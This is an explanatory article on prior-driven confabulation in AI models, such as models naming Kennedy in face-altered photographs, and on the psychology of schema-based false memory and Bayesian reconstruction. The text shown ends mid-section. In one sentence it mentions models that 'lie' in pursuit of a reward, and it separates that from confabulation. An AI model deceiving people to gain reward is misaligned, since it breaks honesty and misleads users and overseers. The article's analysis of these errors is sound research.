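# Prior-driven confabulation in AI models and the schema theory of false memory

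## What is prior-driven confabulation?

Prior-driven confabulation is an error in which a person or an AI model, with no intent to deceive, reports as fact something that is usual in a situation but was absent from the case at hand. In an experiment by the psychologists William Brewer and James Treyens, some people who had spent a short time in an office furnished without books later listed books among the things in the room. Steyvers and Hemmer (2012), discussing this experiment, suggest that people rebuild the scene from their knowledge that most offices contain books. AI models make a very similar mistake with pictures. In *Mandela-Bench*, Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) replaced the public figure's face in famous photographs with a synthetic one and asked models who was in the image. Given an altered photograph of John F. Kennedy, one model inferred from the rest of the scene that the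 man was Kennedy. The most susceptible of the 36 models named the original public figure in 72.7% of its answers.

In both cases the wrong answer would ordinarily be right. Most offices have books, and the original photograph showed Kennedy.

### Prior and evidence

The *prior* is what a person or model expects before taking in the case at hand. Much of what people expect comes from *schemas*, psychologists' term for organised general knowledge of what a kind of place, event or story usually contains. An office schema, for example, includes a desk, a chair, a telephone and books. The *evidence* is what the case itself supplies, such as the room, a list of words, a document or an image.

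An *evidence-driven report* is one whose content changes when the evidence changes. A *prior-driven report* would be much the same if someone altered the evidence or took it away. In symbols, let q be the question, e the evidence and r the report. Then r is prior-driven to the extent that

P(r | q, e) ≈ P(r | q, e′)

where e′ differs from e on the very point that r is about, or is no evidence at all. Removing a lamp from the office tells us nothing about the books. The label also belongs to single items and not to a whole account, since a visitor may remember the chair from having seen it and add the books from habit.

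To catch the error, researchers usually show people something and then ask whether particular items were present, including some that were not. An absent item in the test is a *lure*, and a *typical lure* is one that fits the setting, such as a telephone in an office that had none. Saying "present" is a *hit* if the item was there and a *false alarm* if it was not. Hits alone prove little, because someone who says "present" to everything gets every hit, so researchers need to compare responses to lures that fit the setting with responses to lures that do not. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Constructive Memory* (Schacter, Norman and Koutstaal, 1998) describes an experiment with two patients who had had surgery to separate their brain hemispheres. The patients saw slides of everyday scenes, such as someone making cookies, and then had to pick those slides out from new ones. The two hemispheres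 did equally well on the old slides and on unrelated new slides, but the left made more false alarms than the right on new slides that fitted the scene, a difference that would not have appeared in a test without typical lures.

### Why a correct answer can be prior-driven

In *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, the philosopher Bernecker (2017) describes a woman, Jane, whose depression has convinced her that nobody likes her. Whenever someone is friendly to her, she later remembers that person as unfriendly. One day she meets Jennifer, who really does dislike her and shows it, and Jane's memory of the meeting is accurate. Bernecker denies that this counts as remembering. Jane's memory would have been the same if Jennifer had been kind, so its accuracy is luck.

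Accuracy alone does not reveal this error. If a model answers "Kennedy" for both the altered photograph and the original, its answer for the original is correct. But if it would have said "Kennedy" whatever face was there, the face affected neither answer, and a tester who used only unaltered photographs would find no mistakes. A system that ignored its pictures and always gave the usual answer would do well on any collection of usual pictures. It would fail only on unusual ones, which may be the ones people most need examined.

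Bernecker calls Jane's true memory a "veridical confabulation", departing from the standard definition, which requires falsehood. This section keeps that requirement and uses "prior-driven report" to cover both true and false reports. Bernecker also considers the practical objection that nobody in a clinic can check what a patient would have remembered had the past been different. He replies that experiments test this kind of dependence indirectly when they change one thing and watch for a change in another. The check is much easier with an AI model than with Jane, because the tester can open a new session and ask the same question about a different picture.

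### Weights and context

A language model is a program that continues text. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word), selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model's weights and context determine those probabilities. The *weights* are numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts over an enormous body of text until the model predicts the next token well. They normally stay fixed while people use the model. The *context* is the material of the current session: the user's question, any document pasted in, and the answer so far. Products that appear to remember a user between sessions generally do so by saving notes and putting them back into the context.

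A vision-language model also takes images as input. In the most common design, a separate network divides the image into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers in the same form as the lists that represent tokens. These lists are added to the context along with the question, and the model continues the text as before.

So the prior is in the weights and the evidence is in the context, though this division is only rough. A model needs its weights to interpret the evidence, since without them an image is only numbers. The context can also call up the prior, as when the untouched part of a famous photograph makes one name far more probable than any other. Since every answer draws on the weights, the useful question is whether different evidence would have changed the answer. The procedure does not guarantee that it would. If the image is missing, the model still computes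 a probability for every token and selects one.

### Four errors that look similar

The models may misjudge the photographs through *misperception*, because they cannot tell the new face from the old. To test this, Bao and colleagues cut out the face and showed it alone. Kimi-K3, a large open-weight model, distinguished the replacement from the original on 55 of 119 items, yet it still judged the full photograph authentic on 63.6% of those 55. Misperception is therefore not a sufficient explanation for these items, though it remains a possible one for the other 64. A single wrong name on a single photograph cannot show whether a model misperceived the face or confabulated.

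A prior-driven error leans towards what is typical and will often be the same each time, whereas *random error* has no preferred direction. A visitor whose memory was merely bad would be about as likely to falsely remember a fish tank in the office as a shelf of books. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of random error in a language model. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, the model sometimes gave the right variant of a protein (KRAS G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (G12D), although the instructions were identical.

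*A false belief about the world* is a fault in general knowledge. The visitor to the office has no such fault. Steyvers and Hemmer point out that recalling books there is an error only because the experimenters arranged a room unlike the offices people normally see. A model that repeats a popular misconception from its training text does have this fault. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) calls such a model misinformed and does not count its mistake as confabulation. The distinction matters for repair because better training data would help the misinformed model, whereas the belief that offices tend to contain books is already accurate.

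Lying requires an intention to deceive, which people who confabulate do not have. *Stranger than Fiction*, a 2017 article on everyday confabulation, describes Henry, a man with damage to the front of his brain. He said he had been married for four months, when it had been thirty years. Asked how he came to have four children in that time, he said they were adopted. They were not, but Henry believed what he was saying. Sincerity is harder to establish in a model. Farquhar and colleagues sensibly separate the errors they study from cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward, although the output may look the same. With the photographs, behaviour alone can show little more than that the wrong answer is the typical one and brings the model no evident advantage.

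### "Hallucination" and "confabulation"

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience with no external stimulus, such as hearing a voice in an empty room. The word has a much broader meaning in AI. According to Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, researchers on language software first used it for text that was unfaithful to a source, such as a summary containing things the article did not. They later extended it to false statements about the world and to conflicts with instructions or logic. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to cover all these uses by defining hallucination as an inaccurate internal model of the world that becomes visible to the user. That definition includes naming Kennedy, but it also includes getting the date of a battle wrong with no document or image involved, so the word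 is too broad for the present subject.

"Confabulation" came into the discussion largely as a correction to "hallucination". *LLMs confabulate not hallucinate* (2023), a short blog post, argued that psychology already had a word for making up something plausible when the facts are missing, and that this was the right one. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argued on medical grounds that a language model has no sensory experiences, so it cannot mistake one for reality. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, added that the term is more considerate of people with mental illness and also fits the ordinary storytelling of healthy people. Some object to using any psychiatric word for a machine. De Boer and colleagues do use such words, but say the likeness is in behaviour, not mechanism.

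AI researchers have since given "confabulation" two nearly opposite technical meanings. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues used it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts off the sampling of tokens. Their detector samples ten answers to a question, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they scatter, a quantity called semantic entropy. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* still used the word in this sense in April 2026. Kim and colleagues, also writing in 2026, reserve it for confident errors that persist however one rewords the question or changes the sampling. If any rewording or sampling setting produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". A wrong answer about sotorasib from a model that sometimes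 gets it right is therefore a confabulation under Farquhar's definition but a semantic illusion under Kim's.

Here, "confabulation" has its clinical sense, applied to gaps in the evidence. It means a false report, given as fact without intent to deceive, that fills such a gap with plausible content. This definition only partly overlaps with the two technical ones. Farquhar's group and Kim's group keep the information in the question constant and vary the sampling or the wording, whereas calling a report prior-driven is a claim about what happens when the evidence varies. If a model answers "Kennedy" ten times out of ten, the semantic entropy is zero, and the detector would pass the answer as sound. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge more generally that their method does not help with errors a model makes systematically.

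### False memory and brain damage

The term "confabulation" comes from clinical work with seriously ill patients. The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described it in people with amnesia more than a century ago. Korsakoff syndrome, a memory disorder that results from a lack of vitamin B1 and often follows long alcohol abuse, is still a standard cause. Patients' stories can be bizarre, and some patients act on them. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, a 2013 paper, describes a retired psychiatrist in hospital after a burst blood vessel in the brain who was convinced that she worked at the clinic and kept walking out of her therapy sessions to see patients. According to Schacter and colleagues, people who confabulate like this usually also have poor memory for recent events and are typically unaware that their memories are false.

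The visitor who remembers books has no brain damage. Psychologists call that error a *false memory*, and healthy people make it readily. The evidence suggests that brain damage does not simply produce more of these errors. In studies that Schacter and colleagues review, amnesic patients were less likely than healthy people to accept absent words related in meaning to the words on a list. The patients had retained less of the list's general meaning, so it misled them less. Memory loss is not enough to produce confabulation either. One patient with Korsakoff's disorder confabulated at first, while blood flow was low in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Four months later that blood flow was normal and the confabulation had stopped, but the amnesia remained. This is a single case, but it agrees with the work on frontal damage in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal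 and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a 2018 review that also repeats "honest lying", an old nickname for confabulation.

Clinicians distinguish spontaneous confabulation, like the psychiatrist's, from provoked confabulation, in which a person answers a question by filling a gap with something believable. The 2023 review *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* notes that healthy people can produce gap-filling confabulations too. A model that names Kennedy has also given a believable answer to a question, about material it received moments earlier, and it shows no sign of the wider disorientation that sent the psychiatrist off to her patients. The model is therefore more like the healthy visitor to the office than like the psychiatrist, even though the word "confabulation" comes from descriptions of patients like her.

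## Why do people remember things that were not there?

Psychologists' usual explanation for the books in the office goes back to Frederic Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist who published *Remembering* in 1932. Bartlett gave English students unfamiliar stories. The best known is "The War of the Ghosts", a legend of the Kathlamet people of North America's Pacific coast. The students read a story twice and wrote it out from memory about 15 minutes later, then again after days, months or, in a few cases, years.

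*The Nature and Functions of Schemas* (Brewer and Nakamura, 1984) explains that Bartlett chose strange stories to see what the students would add from their own knowledge. One student changed "paddling a canoe" to "rowing a boat". The many errors like this tended to make the material more regular and conventional. Bartlett concluded that people actively try to connect new material with what they already know, usually without noticing. He called this "effort after meaning".

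### What Bartlett meant by a schema

Bartlett defined a schema as "an active organization of past reactions, or of past experiences". Brewer and Nakamura read this as an unconscious structure that the mind abstracts from many particular cases. Someone who has been in a hundred offices has learned what offices are generally like, so they do not need a stored picture of each one, and their knowledge also covers offices they have never seen. Bartlett's own example was that a skilled tennis player can hit a ball that arrives in an entirely new position, so the skill cannot be a collection of fixed movements.

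Bartlett had two accounts of recall but stated only one openly. In the stated account, a visit to an office slightly alters the visitor's office schema and leaves no separate record, so the visitor later describes the room by inferring from the schema what it probably contained. This easily explains why people recall books that were not there. But Brewer and Nakamura point out that such a visitor could never recall that the typewriter was an Underwood or that one of the chairs was plastic, and people do recall such details. Bartlett himself remarked on how often a trivial or odd detail survived in his students' versions. When he discussed his results, he therefore relied on a second, unstated account, in which recall combines the schema with some record of the particular event. Almost all later schema theorists have adopted this second account.

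If the official account were right, every report about the office would be driven by prior expectations. Under the unofficial account, only some reports of remembered objects need to be, and an experimenter has to find out which ones.

### The office without books

In *Role of Schemata in Memory for Places* (1981), Brewer and Treyens tested the theory on people's memory of a room. An experimenter asked 86 students, one at a time, to wait in what looked like a graduate student's office. It contained a desk, chairs, a typewriter and a coffee pot, along with a skull and a toy top, but no books. Only one chair was free, so everyone saw the room from the same place. After 35 seconds, the experimenter took each student to another room for a memory test, which hardly any of them had expected.

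Thirty students wrote down every object they could remember, with its position, shape, size and colour, and then took a recognition test. Another 29 drew the objects on an outline of the room. The remaining 27 took only the recognition test. The test listed 131 objects, 61 that had been in the room and 70 that had not, and students rated each from 1 (sure it was absent) to 6 (sure it was present).

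Brewer and Treyens also needed to know which objects people expect in an office. Separate raters judged how likely each object was to appear in such a room (its *schema expectancy*) and how noticeable it was (its *saliency*). The researchers needed the saliency rating because people might remember a desk only for its size. Both ratings predicted what the students recalled.

Of the 30 students who wrote lists, 29 included the desk and 29 a chair, but only eight included the skull. Nine listed books, which were not in the room. A few listed other absent objects, such as a filing cabinet, all strongly associated with offices. In the recognition test, the more an absent object belonged in an office, the more confident people were that they had seen it. Brewer and Nakamura argue that this correlation must come from the office schema, since nobody had seen any of these objects. This is good evidence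 that schemas produce false memories, but it does not show that they usually do, because 21 of the 30 students did not list books, even though the experimenters had chosen the missing item well and the students had not been trying to memorise anything.

### Five places where a schema can act

Brewer and Treyens set out five ways a general correlation between expectancy and memory could arise. Brewer and Nakamura later searched the wider literature for experiments that would support each one while ruling out the others.

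The schema might act at *encoding*, by directing attention while the person is still in the room. Theorists disagreed even about the direction of this effect. In Alinda Friedman's 1979 eye-movement study, people looked longest at objects that did not belong in the scene. If attention were all that mattered, people should have remembered the skull better than the desk. Several studies also found that controlling attention made little difference to the usual memory advantage for material that fits a schema.

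A schema might also provide a *framework* for storing new information. John Bransford and Marcia Johnson (1972) read people a passage so obscure that it made sense only with a picture. Those who saw the picture first recalled much more than those who saw it afterwards. If the picture had only helped people guess or search their memories, it should have worked equally well after the passage.

*Integration* means that general knowledge gets mixed in with the memory of an event, which can lead people to remember books in an office that had none. In an experiment by Rebecca Sulin and James Dooling (1974), people read a passage about a character identified to some of them as Helen Keller. A week later, those readers often accepted a sentence stating that the character was blind, which the passage had never mentioned. Integration generally grows stronger with time, as details fade and people rely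 more on general knowledge.

A schema could guide retrieval as well. Richard Anderson and James Pichert (1978) asked people to read a description of a house from the viewpoint of either a burglar or a home buyer. After recalling what they could, the readers switched viewpoint and recalled further details relevant to the new one. In the office experiment, too, among the objects that students later recognised with confidence, those typical of an office were much more likely to have appeared on their written lists. Some students had evidently remembered the skull without thinking to write it down.

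Finally, a schema may affect *communication*, or what people choose to mention. Hardly anyone wrote that the office had a ceiling, presumably because it seemed too obvious to mention. This effect makes people leave out typical items, so it cannot explain why they report so many of them.

Integration is the only one of the five that adds something that was never there. Brewer and Nakamura define it broadly enough to include knowledge a person adds during the test. A student who wrote "books" might have had books in memory since leaving the room, or might have inferred them while writing the answer, and we can't tell which from a written list. Integration also casts doubt on correct answers, since some of the typical objects people add will happen to have been present. Arthur Graesser and colleagues (1980) corrected for this in a study of stories about routine activities, using the rate at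 which people recalled absent actions to estimate how many of the correct ones were guesses. After subtracting these guesses, they found that people remembered the unusual actions better than the typical ones.

### Scripts

Psychologists call a schema for a routine sequence of events a *script*. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson proposed the idea in 1977, partly to explain how readers and computer programs could make sense of very short stories. If John goes to a restaurant, orders lasagna, pays and leaves, any reader knows that he ate, although the story does not mention it.

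People agree closely about what happens in routines such as eating at a restaurant. In *Scripts in Memory for Text* (Bower, Black and Turner, 1979), 33 students listed the actions involved in a restaurant visit, and only four of the 730 actions they mentioned appeared on just one student's list. Another 18 students read 18 short stories about routines, each of which left out many of the usual steps. Twenty minutes later, they tried to write the stories down word for word. When they had read only one story about a type of routine, 19% of what they wrote for it was usual steps that the story had left out. This rose to 31% when they had read two stories of the same type, such as one about visiting a doctor and one about visiting a dentist. A third story made no further difference.

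Bower and colleagues found the same pattern with a recognition test, in which 45 students rated sentences from 1 (sure they had not read it) to 7 (sure they had). When students had read one story per routine, sentences from the stories averaged 5.46, unstated but typical steps 3.91 and other false sentences 1.71. When they had read three, the average for typical steps rose to 4.81. Students also confused some sentences that had little in common on the surface. For example, "The nurse checked John's blood pressure and weight" resembles the X-raying of Bill's teeth only in that both are things an assistant does before the main appointment. The average rating for steps like these rose from 2.73 to 4.73 when the students had read related stories. Bower and colleagues had not balanced their materials for this comparison, and they treat it with caution.

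In the *partial copy model* proposed to explain these results, reading about John's visit to the doctor leaves a record of the sentences and activates the general script for visiting a health professional. Steps mentioned in the story become strongly active, and the script's other steps become weakly active. Both the record and the activation fade. When a test sentence appears, the reader first looks for it among the recorded sentences and, if it is there, quickly and confidently says it was in the story. Otherwise, the reader checks the script. If the sentence matches no step, the reader confidently says it was not in the story. If it matches a step, the answer depends on how active that step is. The reader can tell how active it is, but not whether it was activated by this story, a different one, or just the general idea of going to the doctor.

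Even so, the students relied on more than the script. For stories read without a companion story, they recalled an average of about three of the eight stated actions and fewer than one unstated action, although there were more unstated actions than stated ones.

### Remembering and knowing

A false memory might be just a reasonable guess, or it might feel like a real memory. To find out which, Lampinen and colleagues (2001), in *Recollections of things schematic*, brought people into another room set up as a graduate student's office. Some tried to memorise the room and some did not. In the recognition test, participants who thought an object had been present also said whether they "remembered" it, meaning they could recall the experience of seeing it, or only "knew" it had been there.

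People were especially likely to say they "remembered" atypical objects. Typical objects drew more "know" responses, whether or not they had been in the room, as Lew and Howe (2016) note in *Out of Place, Out of Mind*. The memories behind the high hit rate for desks and chairs may therefore be rather weak. In a second experiment, Lampinen and colleagues tested some people after 48 hours. False "remember" responses rose sharply, most of all among those who had not been trying to memorise the room. This suggests that a vivid recollection soon after the visit is fairly good evidence that an object was there, but that one two days later is much weaker evidence.

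### Objects that do not fit

Schema theory also has to explain why people remember unexpected objects, such as skulls, so well. Several processes seem to contribute. People look at an out-of-place object sooner and for longer, and they may work harder to make sense of it. They also apply a stricter *criterion* to unusual objects, meaning they need more evidence before saying "present". Someone asked about a skull can reason that they would have remembered one. Lew and Howe use this to explain why unusual lures attract so few false alarms.

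How memory stores a routine may also matter. Graesser, Gordon and Sawyer (1979), in *Recognition memory for typical and atypical actions in scripted activities*, tested the hypothesis that memory for a restaurant visit consists of a "pointer" to the general restaurant script plus a "tag" for each action that departs from it. This would save storage but leave no separate record of the typical actions, so people would have trouble telling which ones they had read. *Memory for scripts in young and older adults* compares this hypothesis with the partial copy model, which keeps a record of the typical actions, at least for a while. Both predict that people will falsely recognise typical actions once they have little besides the script to rely on.

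An unexpected result in one of Bower and colleagues' experiments suggests that people can also remember that a routine was changed without remembering how. The researchers scrambled the steps of familiar routines and expected participants to recall them in the normal order. Instead, their orders were almost random. Participants explained that they had remembered the steps were "all mixed up", so when they forgot the order they made up another mixed-up one. They drifted towards the normal order only when the researchers moved some of the steps and left the rest in place.

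People do not always remember unusual details better than ordinary ones. In another experiment, Bower and colleagues added interruptions and irrelevant remarks to stories about routines. Interruptions got in the way of what the character was doing, as when a customer could not read a French menu or a waiter spilled soup. Irrelevant remarks, such as the customer noticing the typeface, did not affect what the character was doing. Participants recalled 53% of the interruptions, 38% of the ordinary steps and 32% of the irrelevant remarks. *Memory for the usual* adds a caution about laboratory scenes, because people seldom meet highly atypical objects in daily life, where most things outside a schema are common.

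The results for rooms also conflict. Brewer and Treyens found that people remembered objects better the more expected they were, while several later studies found better memory for atypical objects. Quent and colleagues (2022) suggest that memory follows a U-shaped curve, with the best performance for objects that are either highly expected or highly unexpected. A study that compares only two levels of expectancy could then find an advantage for either, depending on where the two fall on the curve. According to Brewer and Nakamura, studies of free recall consistently find that people report more of what fits the schema, and almost all the conflicts are in recognition tests.

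People may also remember a surprising object but misremember where it was. Lew and Howe showed people photographs of rooms with ordinary objects sometimes in odd places, such as a pan on a stool in a kitchen. People were better at recalling objects in unexpected places, but they also tended to misremember them as being where they would normally be. If they had seen the pan on the stool, they were more likely to accept a picture of it on the stove than on the floor.

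Xu and Huan (2026) measured the direction of such errors in *Aging Weakens Memory for Schema-Deviant Objects*. They showed 26 young and 29 older adults part of an object, for example a pair of rabbit ears, followed by the whole object. This was either an ordinary rabbit, a magician's hat with rabbit ears, which is odd but makes sense, or a tiger with rabbit ears, which does not. In a test immediately afterwards, participants who recognised the ears had to pick which of the three objects they had seen. The table gives the share of trials on which they wrongly chose the typical object (the rabbit) or the other altered one.

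| Object actually shown | Age group | Chose the typical object | Chose the other altered object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd but sensible (hat) | Young | 4% | 0% |
| Odd but sensible (hat) | Older | 14% | 2% |
| Odd and senseless (tiger) | Young | 7% | 1% |
| Odd and senseless (tiger) | Older | 16% | 8% |

The errors lean towards the typical object in every row, although the difference for young adults in the first row was not statistically significant. Healthy young people made few errors of either sort when tested immediately. The experiment is less informative about whether people remember odd objects better than ordinary ones, because anyone who forgot the object and guessed the usual one would have been right whenever the object was ordinary. Such guesses may help explain why young adults were right on 99% of the ordinary objects and 92% of the senseless ones, and older adults on 91% and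 76%.

### False memories for words

The most widely used test of false memory uses lists of related words. James Deese devised it in 1959, and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived it in *Creating False Memories* (1995), so psychologists call it the *DRM task*. Participants hear a list of words associated with "sleep", such as "bed", "rest", "awake", "tired" and "dream". The word "sleep" itself, called the lure, is not on the list.

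In Roediger and McDermott's first experiment, people wrote down the lure, a related word that was not on the list, for 40% of the lists. On a later recognition test, they accepted 84% of the lures, 86% of the words they had heard, and 2% of unrelated words. In a second experiment with longer lists, false recall rose to 55%. People in that experiment accepted 81% of the lures after a recall test but 72% after doing arithmetic instead, so recalling a list seems to strengthen the error. After the recall test, they also said they "remembered" hearing the lures about as often as the words they had heard.

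These rates are far higher than the nine in thirty who recalled books, but the task is designed to produce errors. Steyvers and Hemmer point out that experimenters in this tradition leave out the item people would most expect, and that the research has focused on memory's failures. The separate question of how often prior knowledge misleads people under ordinary conditions belongs with the Bayesian account of memory.

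One explanation of the DRM error is *activation with failed monitoring*. Hearing "bed" and "tired" activates "sleep" in the listener's mind, and the listener may even consciously think of it. At the test, the listener has to judge whether the word came from the list or from their own thoughts, as source-monitoring theory describes, and gets it wrong. Deese's original data support the role of activation. People falsely recalled a lure most often when the words on its list readily brought it to mind in free association, and some lists with an obvious theme, such as the one for "butterfly", produced almost no false recall. David Gallo and colleagues (1997) found that warning people about the trick made them accept fewer lures, as one would expect if the warning improved their monitoring, but did not eliminate the error.

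*Fuzzy-trace theory*, developed by Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna, holds that people form two separate memories of an experience. *Verbatim* memory keeps the exact content, such as the words on the list. *Gist* memory keeps the general meaning, here that the words related to sleeping. The lure fits the gist, so people reject it only if verbatim memory shows it was not on the list. Because verbatim memory fades faster, false memories should outlast true ones. David Payne and colleagues (1996) found something close to this. Over 24 hours, people recognised fewer of the real words but accepted the lures about as often as before. The theory also fits the finding that amnesic patients make fewer such errors, which Koutstaal, Verfaellie and Schacter (2001), in *Recognizing Identical Versus Similar Categorically Related Common Objects*, attribute to degraded memory for gist.

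The activation account and fuzzy-trace theory both differ from schema theory over where the error comes from. People have an office schema that includes books before they enter the office, but they have no schema of word lists that includes "sleep". In the activation account, the lure comes from links between individual words, which need not form a larger structure. In fuzzy-trace theory, it matches a meaning that the listener has drawn from the list. A false memory of "sleep" is still prior-driven in that people accept the word about as readily as the ones they heard. But the list has to call up the prior, so people who had heard a list of fruits would not report "sleep", whereas someone who had barely glanced at an office might well report books.

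Fuzzy-trace theory also conflicts with the idea of integration, in which general knowledge and the details of an event merge into one memory. Merging may leave nothing with which to correct the result. If the two are stored separately, as fuzzy-trace theory holds, a person who accepted a lure because of its meaning might still reject it when asked to think about the exact words. The activation account is easier to reconcile with schemas. Lew and Howe apply it to scenes, proposing that a kitchen activates the objects kitchens normally contain and that people later mistake some of these for objects they saw.

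### Does memory keep more than schema theory allows?

The most influential criticism of schema theory came from Joseph Alba and Lynn Hasher in *Is Memory Schematic?* (1983). They described a standard version of the theory in which people select what is important, reduce it to its meaning, interpret it using what they know, combine everything into one representation and later reconstruct the event from that. Much of the original detail should therefore be lost. After reviewing the experiments, Alba and Hasher concluded that memory is far richer and more specific than this. People often retain exact wording and minor details, and they may recall things with a better cue that they failed to recall at first. For example, Anderson and Pichert's would-be home buyers could later recall details that mattered only to a burglar, so they must have stored those details while reading as home buyers.

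Alan Gauld and Geoffrey Stephenson (1967) had also raised doubts about Bartlett's data. They repeated his procedure but firmly told some participants not to make anything up. These participants added much less to the story, and people could often pick out their own additions afterwards. This suggests that many of Bartlett's students knowingly filled gaps to make the story readable, in which case their errors reflected how they chose to tell it more than what they remembered.

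Alba and Hasher's standard version of schema theory is close to Bartlett's official account, which few schema theorists accepted. Brewer and Nakamura argued in 1984 that people keep specific details alongside general knowledge, and that the balance between them depends largely on time. In experiments with short delays, people tend to remember details well whether or not they fit the schema. After longer delays, the details have faded and people remember typical items better. Bergman and Roediger (1999) later tested people on Bartlett's own story and found that, over six months, they forgot much of it and distorted a growing share of what they still recalled. Participants' willingness to guess may therefore explain some of Bartlett's results, but probably not all of them.

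This reply makes schema theory compatible with almost any result, unless the theory specifies when people will forget what does not fit the schema and when they will remember it. Brewer and Nakamura accept that the theory needs to explain this. They resolve many of the apparent conflicts by distinguishing recall from recognition and short delays from long ones, but they concede that the evidence on details that are merely irrelevant to a schema remains unsettled.

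Ramey and colleagues (2022) offer a more exact answer. They had people search photographs for objects in expected or unexpected places, and later asked where each object had been. People did better overall when the object had been in an expected place. This advantage was largest for scenes they had never seen, where they could only guess. It shrank as scenes became more familiar and vanished for scenes they could consciously recollect. Knowledge of where things usually are therefore affected answers mainly when people lacked a specific memory. When people recollected a scene but not exactly where its oddly placed object had been, their guesses still tended to avoid the usual place.

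## When is it rational to fill gaps from prior knowledge?

Someone who half remembers a room can leave the gaps empty or fill them with what such rooms usually contain. Leaving them empty avoids false memories but wastes a lot of accurate knowledge. In the Bayesian account of memory, people fill gaps because this makes them more accurate on average, even though they occasionally remember books in an office that had none.

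### Averaging memory with expectation

The account began with simple quantities such as position. Huttenlocher, Hedges and Duncan, in *Categories and Particulars* (1991), asked people to report where they had seen a dot in a circle. People mentally divided the circle into quarters and misplaced each dot towards a central point in its quarter. The researchers proposed that people averaged an imprecise memory of the dot with their knowledge of its category, in this case the quarter.

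Hemmer and Steyvers (2009), in *A Bayesian Account of Reconstructive Memory*, express this idea with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. If μ is the true size of an object and y is what memory supplies, then

P(μ | y) ∝ P(y | μ) × P(μ)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". P(μ) is the prior, or how common that size is among objects of this kind. P(y | μ) is how likely this memory would be if the object really had that size. When both follow a bell curve, the best estimate is a weighted average:

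estimate = w × μ₀ + (1 − w) × ȳ

w = (1/σ₀²) / (1/σ₀² + n/σₘ²)

Here μ₀ is the average size in the category and ȳ is the average of n samples from memory. The variance of sizes in the category is σ₀², and the variance of the errors in memory is σₘ². A *precision* is one divided by a variance, so w is the prior's share of the total precision.

Suppose apples average 0.4 on a size scale from 0 to 1, and someone's memory of a particular apple suggests 0.2. If one memory sample is as precise as the prior, then w, the weight on the prior, is a half and the best estimate is 0.3. With four such samples averaging 0.2, w falls to a fifth and the estimate is 0.24. If apples varied so little in size that the prior was ten times as precise as a single sample, the estimate from one sample would be 0.38.

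This person would have done better to trust memory alone if the apple really was unusually small, but most apples are not. When memory and the prior are equally precise, averaging them halves the mean squared error over many apples compared with memory alone, provided the prior matches the apples people actually see.

To test the theory on familiar objects, Hemmer and Steyvers first had 18 students set the smallest, average and largest plausible sizes for pictures of fruits and vegetables. In the memory phase, 25 students saw such pictures for two seconds each, along with abstract blue shapes, and later adjusted each one to the size they remembered. In every category, they overestimated small sizes and underestimated large ones. Their estimates for fruits and vegetables were also biased towards the usual size of the particular object. A large strawberry and a small apple can take up the same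 space on a screen, but the strawberry's usual size biases the estimate downwards, while the apple's biases it upwards. This second bias was absent for the abstract shapes, which had no usual size.

Prior knowledge also improved accuracy. *Interaction between categorical knowledge and episodic memory across domains* (Hemmer and Persaud, 2014) reports that people reproduced the sizes of fruits and vegetables more accurately than the sizes of shapes, even when they did not remember having seen the object. It also reviews a study in which half the participants correctly or almost correctly recalled the order of events in familiar sequences, while only 5% did as well with sequences that had no expected order.

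Researchers disagree about whether people in these experiments use the average of a whole category. Some reanalysed experiments with simple stimuli and found that estimates leaned towards the last few items, which would require much less knowledge. However, *Categorical perception as inference under uncertainty* reports that the category model accounts for newer data on colour. A lean towards recent items might explain the general pull towards the middle in Hemmer and Steyvers's experiment, but it does not easily explain why people would remember a strawberry as smaller than it was and an apple of the same size as larger.

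### Was there a telephone?

A telephone is either in an office or not, so there is nothing to average, but Bayes' rule still applies. Suppose 90% of offices have a telephone and a visitor has no memory of one. What this lack of memory tells the visitor depends on how often a telephone that was there would leave no trace. Say this happens half the time. An absent telephone usually leaves no trace either, but say that 5% of the time the visitor has a false impression of one, perhaps from some other office. Then

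P(telephone | no memory) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.45 / 0.545 ≈ 0.83

Now suppose the visitor had looked around carefully, so that a telephone would leave no trace only 5% of the time:

P(telephone | no memory) = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 0.32

The prior is the same in both cases, but the careful visitor should now doubt that there was a telephone. People reason this way about a skull when they think they would have remembered one.

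The table shows what happens if each visitor says "yes" whenever a telephone is more likely than not.

| | Poor memory (misses half of telephones) | Good memory (misses 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a telephone if the visitor remembers one | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Probability of a telephone if the visitor remembers none | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Says "yes" in offices with a telephone | 100% | 95% |
| Says "yes" in offices without one | 100% | 5% |
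| Correct across all offices | 90% | 95% |

The visitor with a poor memory says "yes" every time, relying entirely on the prior. This visitor is still right in 90% of offices, only five percentage points below the careful visitor. If an experimenter removes the telephone from every office, the visitor with a poor memory is always wrong, while the careful visitor is wrong 5% of the time. A strong prior therefore does little harm to someone with good evidence, and it harms someone with weak evidence only in unusual offices.

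### Guessing about ordinary scenes

How well this works depends on how well people's expectations predict what real places contain. Steyvers and Hemmer tested this with 24 ordinary photographs of kitchens, offices, dining rooms, hotel rooms and city streets, plus a photograph of the 1981 office. One group saw no pictures and named the objects they would expect in each kind of place. A second group named objects while looking at the photographs, which showed what people could see in them. A third group studied some of the photographs for two or ten seconds each and then listed what they remembered.

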